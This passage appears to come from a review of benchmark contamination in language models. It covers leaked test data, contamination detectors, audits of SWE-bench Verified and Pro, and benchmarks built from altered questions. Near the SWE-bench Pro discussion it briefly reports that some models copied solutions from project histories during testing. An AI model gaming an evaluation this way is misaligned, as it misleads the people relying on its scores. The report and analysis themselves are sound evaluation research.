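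Both versions then received the same clean post-training, using the benchmarks' separate training questions. Some models received supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and others received GRPO, a type of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The gap between the two versions came back, exceeding 2 points in all but one case and reaching 4 points in the smallest model.

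To find out whether the contaminated models had become better at mathematics or only at GSM8K, Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested them on GSMPlus, a set of edited GSM8K questions. Their measure is

d = (contaminated − clean, on GSM8K) − (contaminated − clean, on GSMPlus)

Suppose that after fine-tuning, the contaminated model scores 64% on GSM8K and 41% on GSMPlus, and the clean model scores 60% and 40%. Then d = 4 − 1 = 3, so three of the four points gained on the leaked test, GSM8K, don't carry over to GSMPlus. If the contaminated model also beat the clean one by 4 points on GSMPlus, d would be zero.

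Supervised fine-tuning widened the contaminated models' lead on the leaked tests but not on the clean ones. After GRPO, they led on both, though by less on the clean tests. As model size grew, d rose with supervised fine-tuning and fell with GRPO, in some cases below zero. The GSMPlus result is weaker evidence because a model that remembers a GSM8K question may find the edited version easier. HumanEval, the clean programming test, doesn't have this problem, and the models also gained on it after GRPO. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the leaked text helped partly because it was high quality and used exactly the same prompt as the evaluation.

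All these gaps are small compared with their uncertainty. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval for the gap extends on either side by

1.96 × √(SE²contaminated + SE²clean)

For scores of 64% and 60% on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, this margin of error is 3.7 points. A measured gap of 4 points could therefore reflect a true gap of anywhere from 0.3 to 7.7 points, and a measured gap of 2 points would be compatible with no effect. The interval for d is wider because d combines four scores. The formula treats the two scores as independent, which may overstate the uncertainty because both models answer the same questions. It also leaves out the variation between training runs, which the five pairs of models in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* would help to measure. The evidence for the gap is fairly persuasive because the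 gap recurs across models and subjects. The contrast between the two kinds of post-training, and its trend with size, still need to be replicated.

Schaeffer and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since fine-tuning made their models worse at predicting the test solutions when the training data had contained more than 10 copies of the test. But those models still had a strong memory of the test that fine-tuning could overwrite, while the advantage in Kocyigit and Yildirim's models had already faded.

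### Gains on unseen questions from the same test

In the experiments described so far, the leaked questions were exact copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates, which restate the content of a test question in different words. For example, one MBPP task asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The reference solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, while a matching passage in the training data uses a function that calls itself. A filter that looks for shared strings of words would probably miss this match.

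The researchers searched the published training data of Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo series. A separate model converted each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar numbers, and another language model judged whether the closest matches were true duplicates. The search covered all the post-training data but only 1% of the pretraining data. Even so, it found a semantic duplicate for every MBPP task and for 78% of problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks. A revised version of the paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), adds a second check by a stronger model and puts the CodeForces figure at 76%. Some of these duplicates are loose matches, because the judge could also accept a text that covered only part of a problem or went beyond it.

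Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact copies of about half the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a test of logical deduction, in the data used for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The model scored 18% on ZebraLogic after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the 10.4-point gain in the second stage to better reasoning, because that stage's data contained no copies of the test, and the final 4.5-point gain to the leaked puzzles. The explanation for the final gain is plausible but not certain, since reinforcement learning may have improved the model's reasoning too.

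To measure the effect of duplicates directly, researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. The training examples included worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The MuSR questions used were murder mysteries, and their semantic duplicates were new stories built on almost the same clues.

| Test | Before | Exact copies: seen half | Exact copies: unseen half | Semantic duplicates: seen half | Semantic duplicates: unseen half |
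|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 39.2% | 36.2% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

The model improved by more than 20 points on MuSR mysteries it had never seen, but its score on True Detective, another test based on detective stories, stayed between 27% and 30%. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improves on unseen questions from the same test but not on related tests. Training on ZebraLogic likewise did not improve results on a set of school science questions, although these are only distantly related to logic puzzles.

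In one clear exception, training on semantic duplicates of MBPP tasks raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%. The gain is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so it may be partly luck. The researchers suggest that the duplicates' varied solutions required the model to learn something more general.

The MuSR result is the most trustworthy of the three because the researchers found nothing like its mysteries in Olmo 3's training data. That data already contained copies of many ZebraLogic puzzles, including some from the supposedly unseen half. Fine-tuning may have helped the model recall answers it had learned earlier, as in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment.

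The first experiment used far more test data than a developer would plausibly let in by accident. In a second, the researchers replaced 5% of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with duplicates of half the MuSR mysteries, four for each. In the revised paper, Spiesberger and colleagues report that this raised Olmo 3's score on the other half by 11.4 points over a model fine-tuned on clean data. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen series gained 9.9 and 11.4 points. The first version of the paper reported a gain of only about 5 points for Olmo 3 and none for the one Qwen model tested, so the size of the effect is still uncertain. The researchers also based the amount of duplication on MBPP, whose simple tasks appear all over the web, whereas MuSR's mysteries had no natural duplicates.

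Bordt and colleagues saw no such benefit for held-out questions, but their models were smaller and were trained on the questions scattered through web text, without worked solutions from a stronger model. Under the conditions of the MuSR experiment, holding back half of a benchmark wouldn't reveal the leak. The improvement on the unseen half is a capability gain, but a very narrow one, and measuring how narrow requires a different test of the same skill.

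### Practising for a type of test

A developer can produce narrow gains without leaking any questions at all. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They described each model's accuracy *A* by

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where *C* is again the computation used in pretraining, *c* is the point at which scores start to rise and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. It was 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and 19 points on GSM8K.

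The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead became small and statistically insignificant. The older models gained far more from the practice, which suggests that the newer ones had already had similar practice. Rankings also changed, with the average model moving 7.7 places on GSM8K.

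Leaked questions could also explain the lead, so the researchers varied the format of the test. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally score a model by which answer it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. The newer models had no significant lead in that format, but a large one appeared when the researchers listed the same answers as lettered options, as MMLU does. When they converted MMLU to the continuation format, the newer models' lead disappeared. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have been better at answering lettered questions, without necessarily knowing more.

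For GSM8K the interpretation is less obvious. A model that practises on 600,000 mathematics problems may really get better at mathematics, and the newer model's skill isn't an illusion just because an older model can catch up this way. Chollet says developers can "buy" this kind of skill with data. Giving two models equal practice is a fair way to compare how efficiently their developers used computation, but finding out what a released model can do requires testing it as it is.

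### Extending the results to frontier models

Schaeffer, Bordt, Kocyigit, Spiesberger and their colleagues put test questions into the training data of models with at most 9 billion parameters. Their results don't show how a leak would affect the largest models, because model size and the amount of training text have opposite effects. When Bordt and colleagues held the amount of text fixed, four copies of the test questions raised the score of a 124-million-parameter model by 5 points and that of a 1.6-billion-parameter model by 20, so larger models memorise more from the same number of copies. But larger models also train on more text, which weakens the effect of those copies.

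It is also uncertain how quickly large models forget test questions. OLMo-7B needed about six times as much further training text as a version one-sixth its size to lose the same share of its gain. If that proportion held, a model with 405 billion parameters would need about 59 times as much as OLMo-7B, but no one has run that experiment. Bordt and colleagues cite Meta's estimate that contamination may have added up to 8 points to Llama 3's score on one common-sense benchmark and 14 points on another. Meta compared contaminated and clean questions in the same model rather than two matched models, so differences in question difficulty may account for some of the estimated gain.

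Even deliberately training a capable model on test questions has a limited effect. In *Gaperon* (2025), developers continued training a family of English and French models on benchmark test sets. The gains were smaller than they had expected, and brought the models level with the best comparable ones but not far beyond. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three copies of six benchmarks mixed with 10,000 clean examples. This version averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a version fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples and 61.2% for one fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples.

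In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, four copies of the test questions added nearly 16 points to one model's score, while 12 copies made no measurable difference to another model that had trained for much longer. For a finished frontier model, perhaps nobody knows how many copies the training data contained. An evaluator who doesn't know the number, timing and wording of the copies can't use these results to correct a score, and has to look for signs of memorisation in the model itself.

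## Checking released models for memorised test questions

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to judge from a model's behaviour whether it has seen a test. The developer can search the data for the test's wording. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners in April 2026, reports such a search for CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts from scientific papers. The search found most of the test's question-and-answer pairs in the pretraining data.

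Finding a test question in the training data doesn't show that the model relied on it. Mythos Preview scored higher on altered versions of 100 CharXiv questions than on the originals, so Anthropic concluded that contamination had probably added little to its score. Anthropic left out the score for MMMU-Pro, a test that draws on exams and textbooks, because it found many of the images in its training data and couldn't easily write comparable new questions. Searches for exact text also tend to miss duplicates that are worded differently.

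### What outsiders can measure

An outsider can have a model generate text and compare it with the test, as Qin and colleagues did when ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out GSM8K questions that nobody had given it. A long word-for-word match is strong evidence of memorisation, since a model is very unlikely to produce a whole question by chance. Finding no match is only weak evidence against memorisation, because a model may have stored an answer without the question's wording, and a model trained as an assistant may answer a question instead of continuing the file as a base model would.

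Other detectors use the model's loss, which tends to be lower on text from its training data. But simple or repetitive text has a low loss even when new to the model. Min-K% therefore uses only the least probable tokens, for example the lowest 5%, because unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns a very low probability. Another detector, the zlib ratio, compares the loss with how much an ordinary compression program shrinks the text.

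These signals are too noisy to settle whether a model has seen one particular question. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) describes two methods that pool evidence from many questions. LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect texts with a set of similar texts that the model can't have seen. It calculates several confidence scores for every text, uses some of the texts to learn how best to combine the scores, and checks on the remaining texts whether the suspect set looks more familiar than the comparison set. When no comparison set exists, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains another language model to write new endings for the suspect texts, then checks whether the audited model's confidence helps to tell the real endings from the artificial ones.

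Oren and colleagues proposed a test in 2024 that uses the order of the questions. If a benchmark lists its questions in no particular order, a model that wasn't trained on the file should assign the published order no higher a probability than a random one. An evaluator can calculate the model's probability for the whole file in the published order and in 99 shuffled orders. There is a 1% chance that such a model will assign the highest of the 100 probabilities to the published order. The test fails if the benchmark groups its questions by subject, because even a model that wasn't trained on the file might then assign the published order a higher probability. It also misses leaks in which the questions were scattered through the training data.

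### How examples change a model's confidence

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, introduced a detector called CoDeC. It works in four steps:

1. Measure the model's average log-probability per token on a question from the test.
2. Put another question from the same test in front of it and measure again.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second.
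4. Repeat for the whole test, and report the share of questions on which confidence fell.

Suppose a model's average on the egg question is −1.2 when the question appears alone and −1.0 when it follows another GSM8K question. The difference is +0.2, so the added example raised the model's confidence. If the averages were −0.3 and −0.4, the difference would be −0.1, and the question would count towards the contamination score. If confidence fell for 850 of a test's 1,000 questions, the test would score 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat any score above 80% as a warning sign.

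CoDeC is based on the idea that an example teaches a model something about an unfamiliar test, such as its format and vocabulary. A model that has already trained on the test has little left to learn from the example, which may even disrupt its recall. In trials on 13 models with known training data, CoDeC almost perfectly separated datasets the models had seen from those they had not. A randomly chosen seen dataset had a 99.9% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen unseen one, compared with 89.6% for the zlib ratio and 75.7% for plain loss.

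But the seen datasets included parts of large training collections, while the unseen ones were recent benchmarks, news and websites, so CoDeC may have been detecting familiarity with a kind of text. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, its CoDeC score also rose on MMLU questions it had not seen. They accept that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset was in the training data. CoDeC therefore can't distinguish a model that has memorised a test from one that was trained on similar questions, and only the first would lose its advantage on new questions of the same type.

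### An audit of three detectors

In June 2026, Zarzecki and colleagues published an audit of CoDeC and both forms of dataset inference on models whose training data they knew. Benchmarks often come in two parts, one that developers may train on and one for testing. The detectors had to say whether a model had trained on each part. They were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. Adding up the audit's separate results gives these totals, with inconclusive CoDeC scores counted as failures:

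| Detector | Correct | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 | 144 | 73% |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 | 47 | 53% |
| CoDeC | 71 | 144 | 49% |

LLM Dataset Inference gave 28 correct answers out of 32 when the comparison texts came from the same collection as the suspect ones. It did worse on real benchmarks, where it wrongly reported that all three sizes of OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the two parts of each benchmark being compared differ in difficulty or style, and that the method treated this difference as a sign of training. In this part of the audit, the model had trained on the questions in only 3 of 18 cases. A detector that always answered "no" would have got 15 right, while LLM Dataset Inference got 12 and CoDeC got 9.

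Benchmarks are too small for Post-Hoc Dataset Inference. With only 2,000 texts to learn from, the second language model wrote endings so unlike the real ones that a classifier could usually spot them without using the audited model. When the researchers used endings from a model trained on nearly the whole collection, correct answers rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. CoDeC gave nearly the same score to the seen and unseen parts of a dataset, as its trials on MMLU would suggest.

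Zarzecki and colleagues also tried two of the detectors on company models with undisclosed training data. LLM Dataset Inference flagged GSM8K's training questions in every model family except Google's Gemma 3, and they infer that Gemma 3 probably had not trained on them. That inference seems too confident, since the same detector missed one set of medical training questions in all seven models known to have trained on it.

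### How much contamination can go unnoticed

A detector may find nothing because the model hasn't seen the test questions, or because it had little chance of detecting the ones the model had seen. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, from August 2026, shows how to tell these cases apart. Let α be the fraction of questions that the model has seen, *m* the number of questions checked, and *e* the detector's efficacy, which is the difference between its average scores on seen and unseen questions, measured in standard deviations of the unseen-question scores.

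If only a fraction α of the questions leaked, the average over the whole test shifts by αe standard deviations. Random variation in that average shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. So the strength of the signal is αe√m, and the smallest leak that a detector will catch 80% of the time, with a 5% rate of false alarms, is about

α = 2.486 / (e√m)

Halving the smallest detectable leak takes four times as many questions. To test how well the detector works on different types of leak, the researchers trained a 160-million-parameter model on four copies of each of 200 reading questions. Exact copies shifted the detector's score by 1.01 standard deviations, paraphrases by 0.70 and questions with their words shuffled by 0.44. Using these shifts as *e*, the smallest leak a detector could reliably catch in a 500-question benchmark is 11% of the questions for exact copies, 16% for paraphrases and 25% for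 shuffled versions. When only the answers leaked, the shift was indistinguishable from zero, so a larger benchmark wouldn't have helped this detector.

These figures are optimistic. In all nine further trials that passed the paper's checks, the formula recommended too few questions, and the detector caught the leak between 1% and 74% of the time instead of 80%. Calculating *e* also requires two sets of similar questions, one that the model is known to have seen and one that it is known not to have seen, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model. The paper offers a stricter method that gives a guaranteed lower limit on α, but certifying a leak of 10–20% would take at least 3,500 questions in each group, far more than most benchmarks contain. A report that a detector found "no evidence of contamination" is therefore of little use unless it also gives the smallest leak the detector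 could have found.

### Rankings and absolute scores

Contamination might matter less if it helped every model equally. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, September 2026) compared the scores of 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. Memorised answers often fail when the wording changes, so a lower score on the paraphrases suggests memorisation.

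Paraphrasing can make questions harder for any model, contaminated or not. On HellaSwag, uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, so Xiao and Cheng corrected each model's gap between original and paraphrased questions by subtracting the gap for an uncontaminated model. They checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Models trained on the test questions had an average corrected gap of 18.7 points, while two models trained only on the permitted training questions had a gap of about −1 point.

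The public models ranked almost identically on the original and paraphrased questions, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only 3 of the 188 model-benchmark combinations showed an unusual advantage on the original questions over both paraphrases and newly written questions. The largest advantage was 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. The method can detect larger distortions, since one deliberately contaminated model fell 17 places on GSM8K when ranked on paraphrases instead.

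This is good evidence about rankings of models from around 2024. Some of the agreement is unsurprising, because the 47 models differ widely in ability and a few extra points seldom move one past another. The study doesn't show how much contamination raised the public models' scores, because Xiao and Cheng measured each model against the others, so any advantage they all shared would cancel out. The evidence that contamination raises scores comes from the deliberately contaminated models and from earlier research.

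Absolute scores matter when a developer has set a fixed threshold. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 80% on a test, and every model has memorised 40% of the questions. A model that can solve 70% of the rest scores 82% and triggers the safeguards early, even though the ranking is correct. If the developer then decides that this model is harmless and raises the threshold to 85%, a later model that has memorised nothing could solve 84% of the questions without triggering the safeguards.

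### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench, published in 2023, consists of real bug reports from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. The reference patch is the change the project's programmers made. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

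OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests or descriptions. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose these problems for review because o3 struggled with them, but the 82 or so faulty problems alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500.

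Many of the faulty tests required details that the bug report never mentioned. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the report doesn't give. A model that fixes the bug but gives its function another name fails, while a model that remembers the reference patch passes. Such tests make memory more useful, because programming skill can't reliably supply the missing name.

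OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per problem to find out what they had memorised. All three reproduced reference patches or exact details of them. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out one change, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's ID number. GPT-5 had seen the patches and could have revealed parts of them, so a separate model checked the strongest cases for hints.

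This shows that the models had memorised some problems, but OpenAI doesn't say how many, so it is hard to assess the company's claim that rising scores "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark". Leaked answers are also hard to separate from ordinary knowledge. For example, GPT-5.2 solved a problem in Django, a web framework, after recalling that a setting called `edit_only` arrived in about version 4.1. A programmer who had read Django's release notes would know that too. This knowledge is useful for working with Django, but it wouldn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

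OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because OpenAI's probes had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation in it. The next day, the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random problems from the benchmark. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. For example, one problem required a way to register on a website without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Another problem's tests required the program to give a wrong answer.

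OpenAI later reached a similar conclusion about SWE-bench Pro. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the problems to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. The company estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. These faults can bias scores in either direction, because overly strict tests lower them and lenient tests raise them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories during the test.

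### Anthropic's memorisation filter

Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 80.8% and 53.4%. Anthropic saw signs of memorisation on both benchmarks and on a multilingual version. In one case, Mythos Preview built and tested its own solution, then reproduced the reference patch's exact helper functions, apparently from memory.

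To estimate the effect, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every solution with the reference patch and give a probability from 0 to 1 that the solution came from memory. The model looked for signs such as identical comments and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also searched for copied comments. If either check flagged any attempt at a problem by any model, Anthropic removed that problem for all the models compared.

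Anthropic repeated the calculation at every cut-off from strict to lenient, and Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead throughout. At a cut-off of 0.7, which removed 8–15% of each benchmark, its lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic first says that memorisation is "not a primary explanation" for the improvement, then makes the stronger claim that memorisation "does not explain" it.

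*How good is Mythos?*, an outside comparison of published scores, still lists possible memorisation as a concern about the SWE-bench Pro result. The main objection to Anthropic's argument is that the filter removes only the memorised solutions it detects. Suppose a model has memorised 200 of 500 problems and can solve 70% of the other 300. It gets 200 + 210 = 410 right, or 82%, so memorisation has added 12 points. A filter that detects half of the memorised solutions removes 100 problems, leaving 310 correct answers out of 400, or 77.5%, a drop of only 4.5 points. Even a filter that detected 90% of them would leave a score of about 72%, still above 70%.

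Trying many cut-offs doesn't solve this problem if the auditor gives some memorised solutions a low probability. A model that has memorised how a patch works but writes it differently may leave no sign for the auditor to find.

Comparison with an older model helps only if we know how much the older model had memorised. Here are two possible predecessors with the same raw score:

| | Newer model | Predecessor A | Predecessor B |
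|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised problems | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Success rate on the rest | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Raw score | 82% | 70% | 70% |
| Filtered score | 77.5% | 62.5% | 70% |

The newer model leads both A and B by 12 points before filtering. Filtering widens its lead over A, a much less able model that had memorised the same problems, to 15 points. The newer model still leads B by 7.5 points after filtering, even though it is no more able than B. Anthropic reports that filtering somewhat narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6, which suggests that Mythos Preview had memorised more of the flagged problems. The company says its results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder ones.

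Memorisation probably doesn't account for most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, consistent with Anthropic's first statement, but the filter can't support the stronger claim that it accounts for none. If Mythos were no more skilled than Opus and Opus had memorised nothing, Mythos would need to have memorised about 383 of the 731 problems to score 77.8%. If the filter then removed 88 problems (12%), all of them memorised, Mythos's score would fall to about 74.8%. This would narrow the lead by 3 points, which is within the range that Anthropic reports. But the auditor would have missed more than three quarters of the memorised solutions. Its probabilities would also have to be nearly useless, because otherwise the strictest cut-offs would have removed most of the memorised problems and much of the lead with them.

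OpenAI's audit gives another reason for caution about the absolute score. OpenAI considered 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified extremely difficult or impossible to pass fairly. Mythos Preview passed about 469 problems, so even if it solved all of the other 418, it also passed at least about 51 of those 82. It may have guessed some of the missing requirements from the surrounding code, but it could also have passed by reproducing memorised patches.

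Private tests are better evidence that the model has improved, because the reference patches can't have been in its training data. Anthropic cites gains on internal coding benchmarks that no training collection contains, but gives no scores for them in its discussion of memorisation. If Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by about 24 points on private problems of the same type and difficulty as those in SWE-bench Pro, memorisation wouldn't be needed to explain its lead on that benchmark. A smaller lead on the private problems would leave part of the SWE-bench Pro lead unexplained. *How good is Mythos?* puts the model one or two months ahead of the general trend on many good benchmarks and about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro. The extra month or two could come from memorised solutions or from a particular strength in coding.

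In June 2026, Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. It referred readers to the April analysis of Mythos Preview for the memorisation checks.

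## Altered versions of known questions

Suppose an evaluator changes a question so that Janet's ducks lay 21 eggs a day instead of 16. A model that does the arithmetic answers $28, while a model that recalls the published solution answers $18. Evaluators can alter a whole benchmark this way, changing the details that a memorised answer depends on but keeping the required reasoning the same. They then attribute the drop in score to reliance on memory. Schaeffer and colleagues trained models on the MATH test and then gave them altered versions of its questions. The models' scores fell to the level of models that had never seen the test.

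The formula S = m + (1 − m)g shows what the drop measures. On altered questions m should be zero, so the score is simply the rate at which the model solves them. Call that rate g′, because the altered questions may not be exactly as hard as the originals. The drop is then

S − g′ = m(1 − g) + (g − g′)

Here m(1 − g) is the contribution of memory and g − g′ is the change in difficulty. If m = 0.4 and g = 0.5, memory adds 20 points. If the altered questions are also harder, with g′ = 0.4, the score drops by 30 points, and an evaluator who ignores difficulty will attribute the whole drop to memory.

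### New numbers and new rules

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-Symbolic, which turns grade-school word problems into templates and fills them with new names and numbers. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) had already made a more drastic change by altering the rules of 11 tasks. For example, models had to add two-digit numbers in base 8, 9, 11 or 16, run programs in an imaginary version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and judge chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped places.

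*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) uses the sum 14 + 57 in base 8, where the digits run from 0 to 7 and "10" means eight. Adding 4 and 7 gives eleven, which is one eight and three units, so we write 3 and carry 1. Then 1 + 5 + 1 = 7, and the answer is 73. A model that adds in base 10 will output 71.

A model might also fail because it misunderstood the instruction. To check this, Wu and colleagues asked a simpler question under the same rules, such as which number comes next (in base 8, 60 follows 57). GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the ordinary versions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

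Wu and colleagues' check doesn't show that the two versions are equally hard. Most people know by heart that 4 + 7 is 11, but they need an extra step to convert this to base 8. Wu and colleagues say that their interpretation of the drop requires the two versions to be similarly hard, and they chose the number bases partly for this reason.

Comparing models with people can help show whether altering a question made it harder. *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?* (2024) tested GPT-4 and students on problems written in several forms. GPT-4 scored 94% when the problems were in mathematical form and 70% when the wording disguised them, while the students averaged 63% on the mathematical form and 74% on the disguised one. The disguise evidently didn't make the problems harder for people, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain GPT-4's 24-point drop.

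Newer models seem to cope better with unfamiliar symbols. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) replaced the terms in the written rules of 35 games and asked models to work out the state of play several steps ahead. Accuracy fell only mildly. It fell least with random strings of letters and most with ordinary dictionary words, apparently because the words' usual meanings clashed with their roles in the game.

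### Linguistics puzzles in disguised spelling

Changing the numbers in a question may not be enough, because the question still resembles many that the model has seen. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore disguised whole languages in *LingOly-TOO*. They took 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives words or phrases in a language with their translations, and the solver has to infer the rules and translate something new. A model that already knows the language can skip the inference, so they removed the language's name and respelled its words.

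The respelling has to preserve the pattern that the solver is looking for. The Turkish suffix for "without" is *-siz* if the last vowel before it is e or i, *-suz* after o or u, *-süz* after ö or ü, and *-sız* after a or ı. Each pair of vowels must therefore move together. In this simplified example, e and i become o and u, while o and u become ö and ü:

| Meaning | Turkish | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
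| sugar / without sugar | şeker / şekersiz | şokor / şokorsuz |
| salt / without salt | tuz / tuzsuz | tüz / tüzsüz |
| house / without a house | ev / ? | ov / ? |

The Turkish answer is *evsiz*, and the respelled answer is *ovsuz*. A solver can work this out by noticing that *şokor*, whose last vowel is also o, takes *-suz*. Knowing the Turkish word for "homeless" no longer helps. If the respelling had changed e to o but i to ı, the suffix would not match the preceding vowel in the same way, and the puzzle would be harder.

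Khouja and colleagues made up to six respellings of each problem and tested 15 model versions. The best scores were about 59% on the original problems and 48% on the respelled ones. Memorised answers can't explain the whole drop, because scores also fell on five problems that were not yet online, from 25% to 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 16% to 9% for GPT-4o. Knowledge of the languages is a better explanation, because the drop was largest for languages with a lot of available text, averaging 59 points for the Japanese and Finnish problems. GPT-4o also correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh even when the researchers removed the information needed to solve the problem.

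To test whether respelling makes the problems harder for people, they also gave 172 volunteers one of six easy problems each, in either its original or a respelled form. The average score was 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the respelled versions, a drop of 5.7 points. On the same six problems, the main analysis gives an average drop of 8.6 points for the models, but 5.8 for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. An appendix gives an average drop of 12.8 points for all the models.

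If the reasoning models lost no more than the volunteers did, their drop on these problems may not reflect reliance on knowledge. But the comparison is imprecise, because the volunteers could have scored about 9% by guessing and so had few points to lose, and because nobody has run the same trial on the harder problems.

Tokenization may also lower scores, since an unusual spelling can split into tokens that were rare in the model's training data. To test this, the researchers had one model, Aya-23-35B, process the words one character at a time. Its score on respelled problems fell from 5.0% to 3.5%, and they infer that tokenization doesn't explain why models do worse on these problems. Aya-23-35B isn't a very good test of this, because it scores below 10% even on the original problems.

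### Real facts and invented names

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) built two collections of documents from the same network of about 161,000 facts. One uses real names, and the other replaces them with invented names of the same type. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. General knowledge, such as the fact that universities have students, still applies in the invented world.

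One question asks who gave their name to the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born. The steps are Reynolds, Vancouver, George Vancouver. In the invented world they are Derek Veylan, Metronis, Altheon Metronis. Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage as

KA = score with real names − score with invented names

In a closed-book test, the score with invented names should be close to zero, so the knowledge advantage (KA) measures what the model can answer from memory. In an open-book test, the documents contain every fact in both worlds, so a model that relied only on them should do equally well in each. If a model scores 50% with real names and 0% with invented names closed-book, then 80% and 65% open-book, the documents have reduced its KA from 50 points to 15. Gu and colleagues found that access to the documents narrowed the gap without closing it.

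The remaining gap may reflect memory rather than reasoning. If the search misses the page with Reynolds's birthplace, the model can supply "Vancouver" from memory, but not "Metronis".

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by putting the whole document in the prompt. They wrote 12 questions about each of 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles, then made ten fictitious versions of each text with new names, dates and numbers. Rules kept the new details consistent. For example, if a text reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the replacement numbers must also add up.

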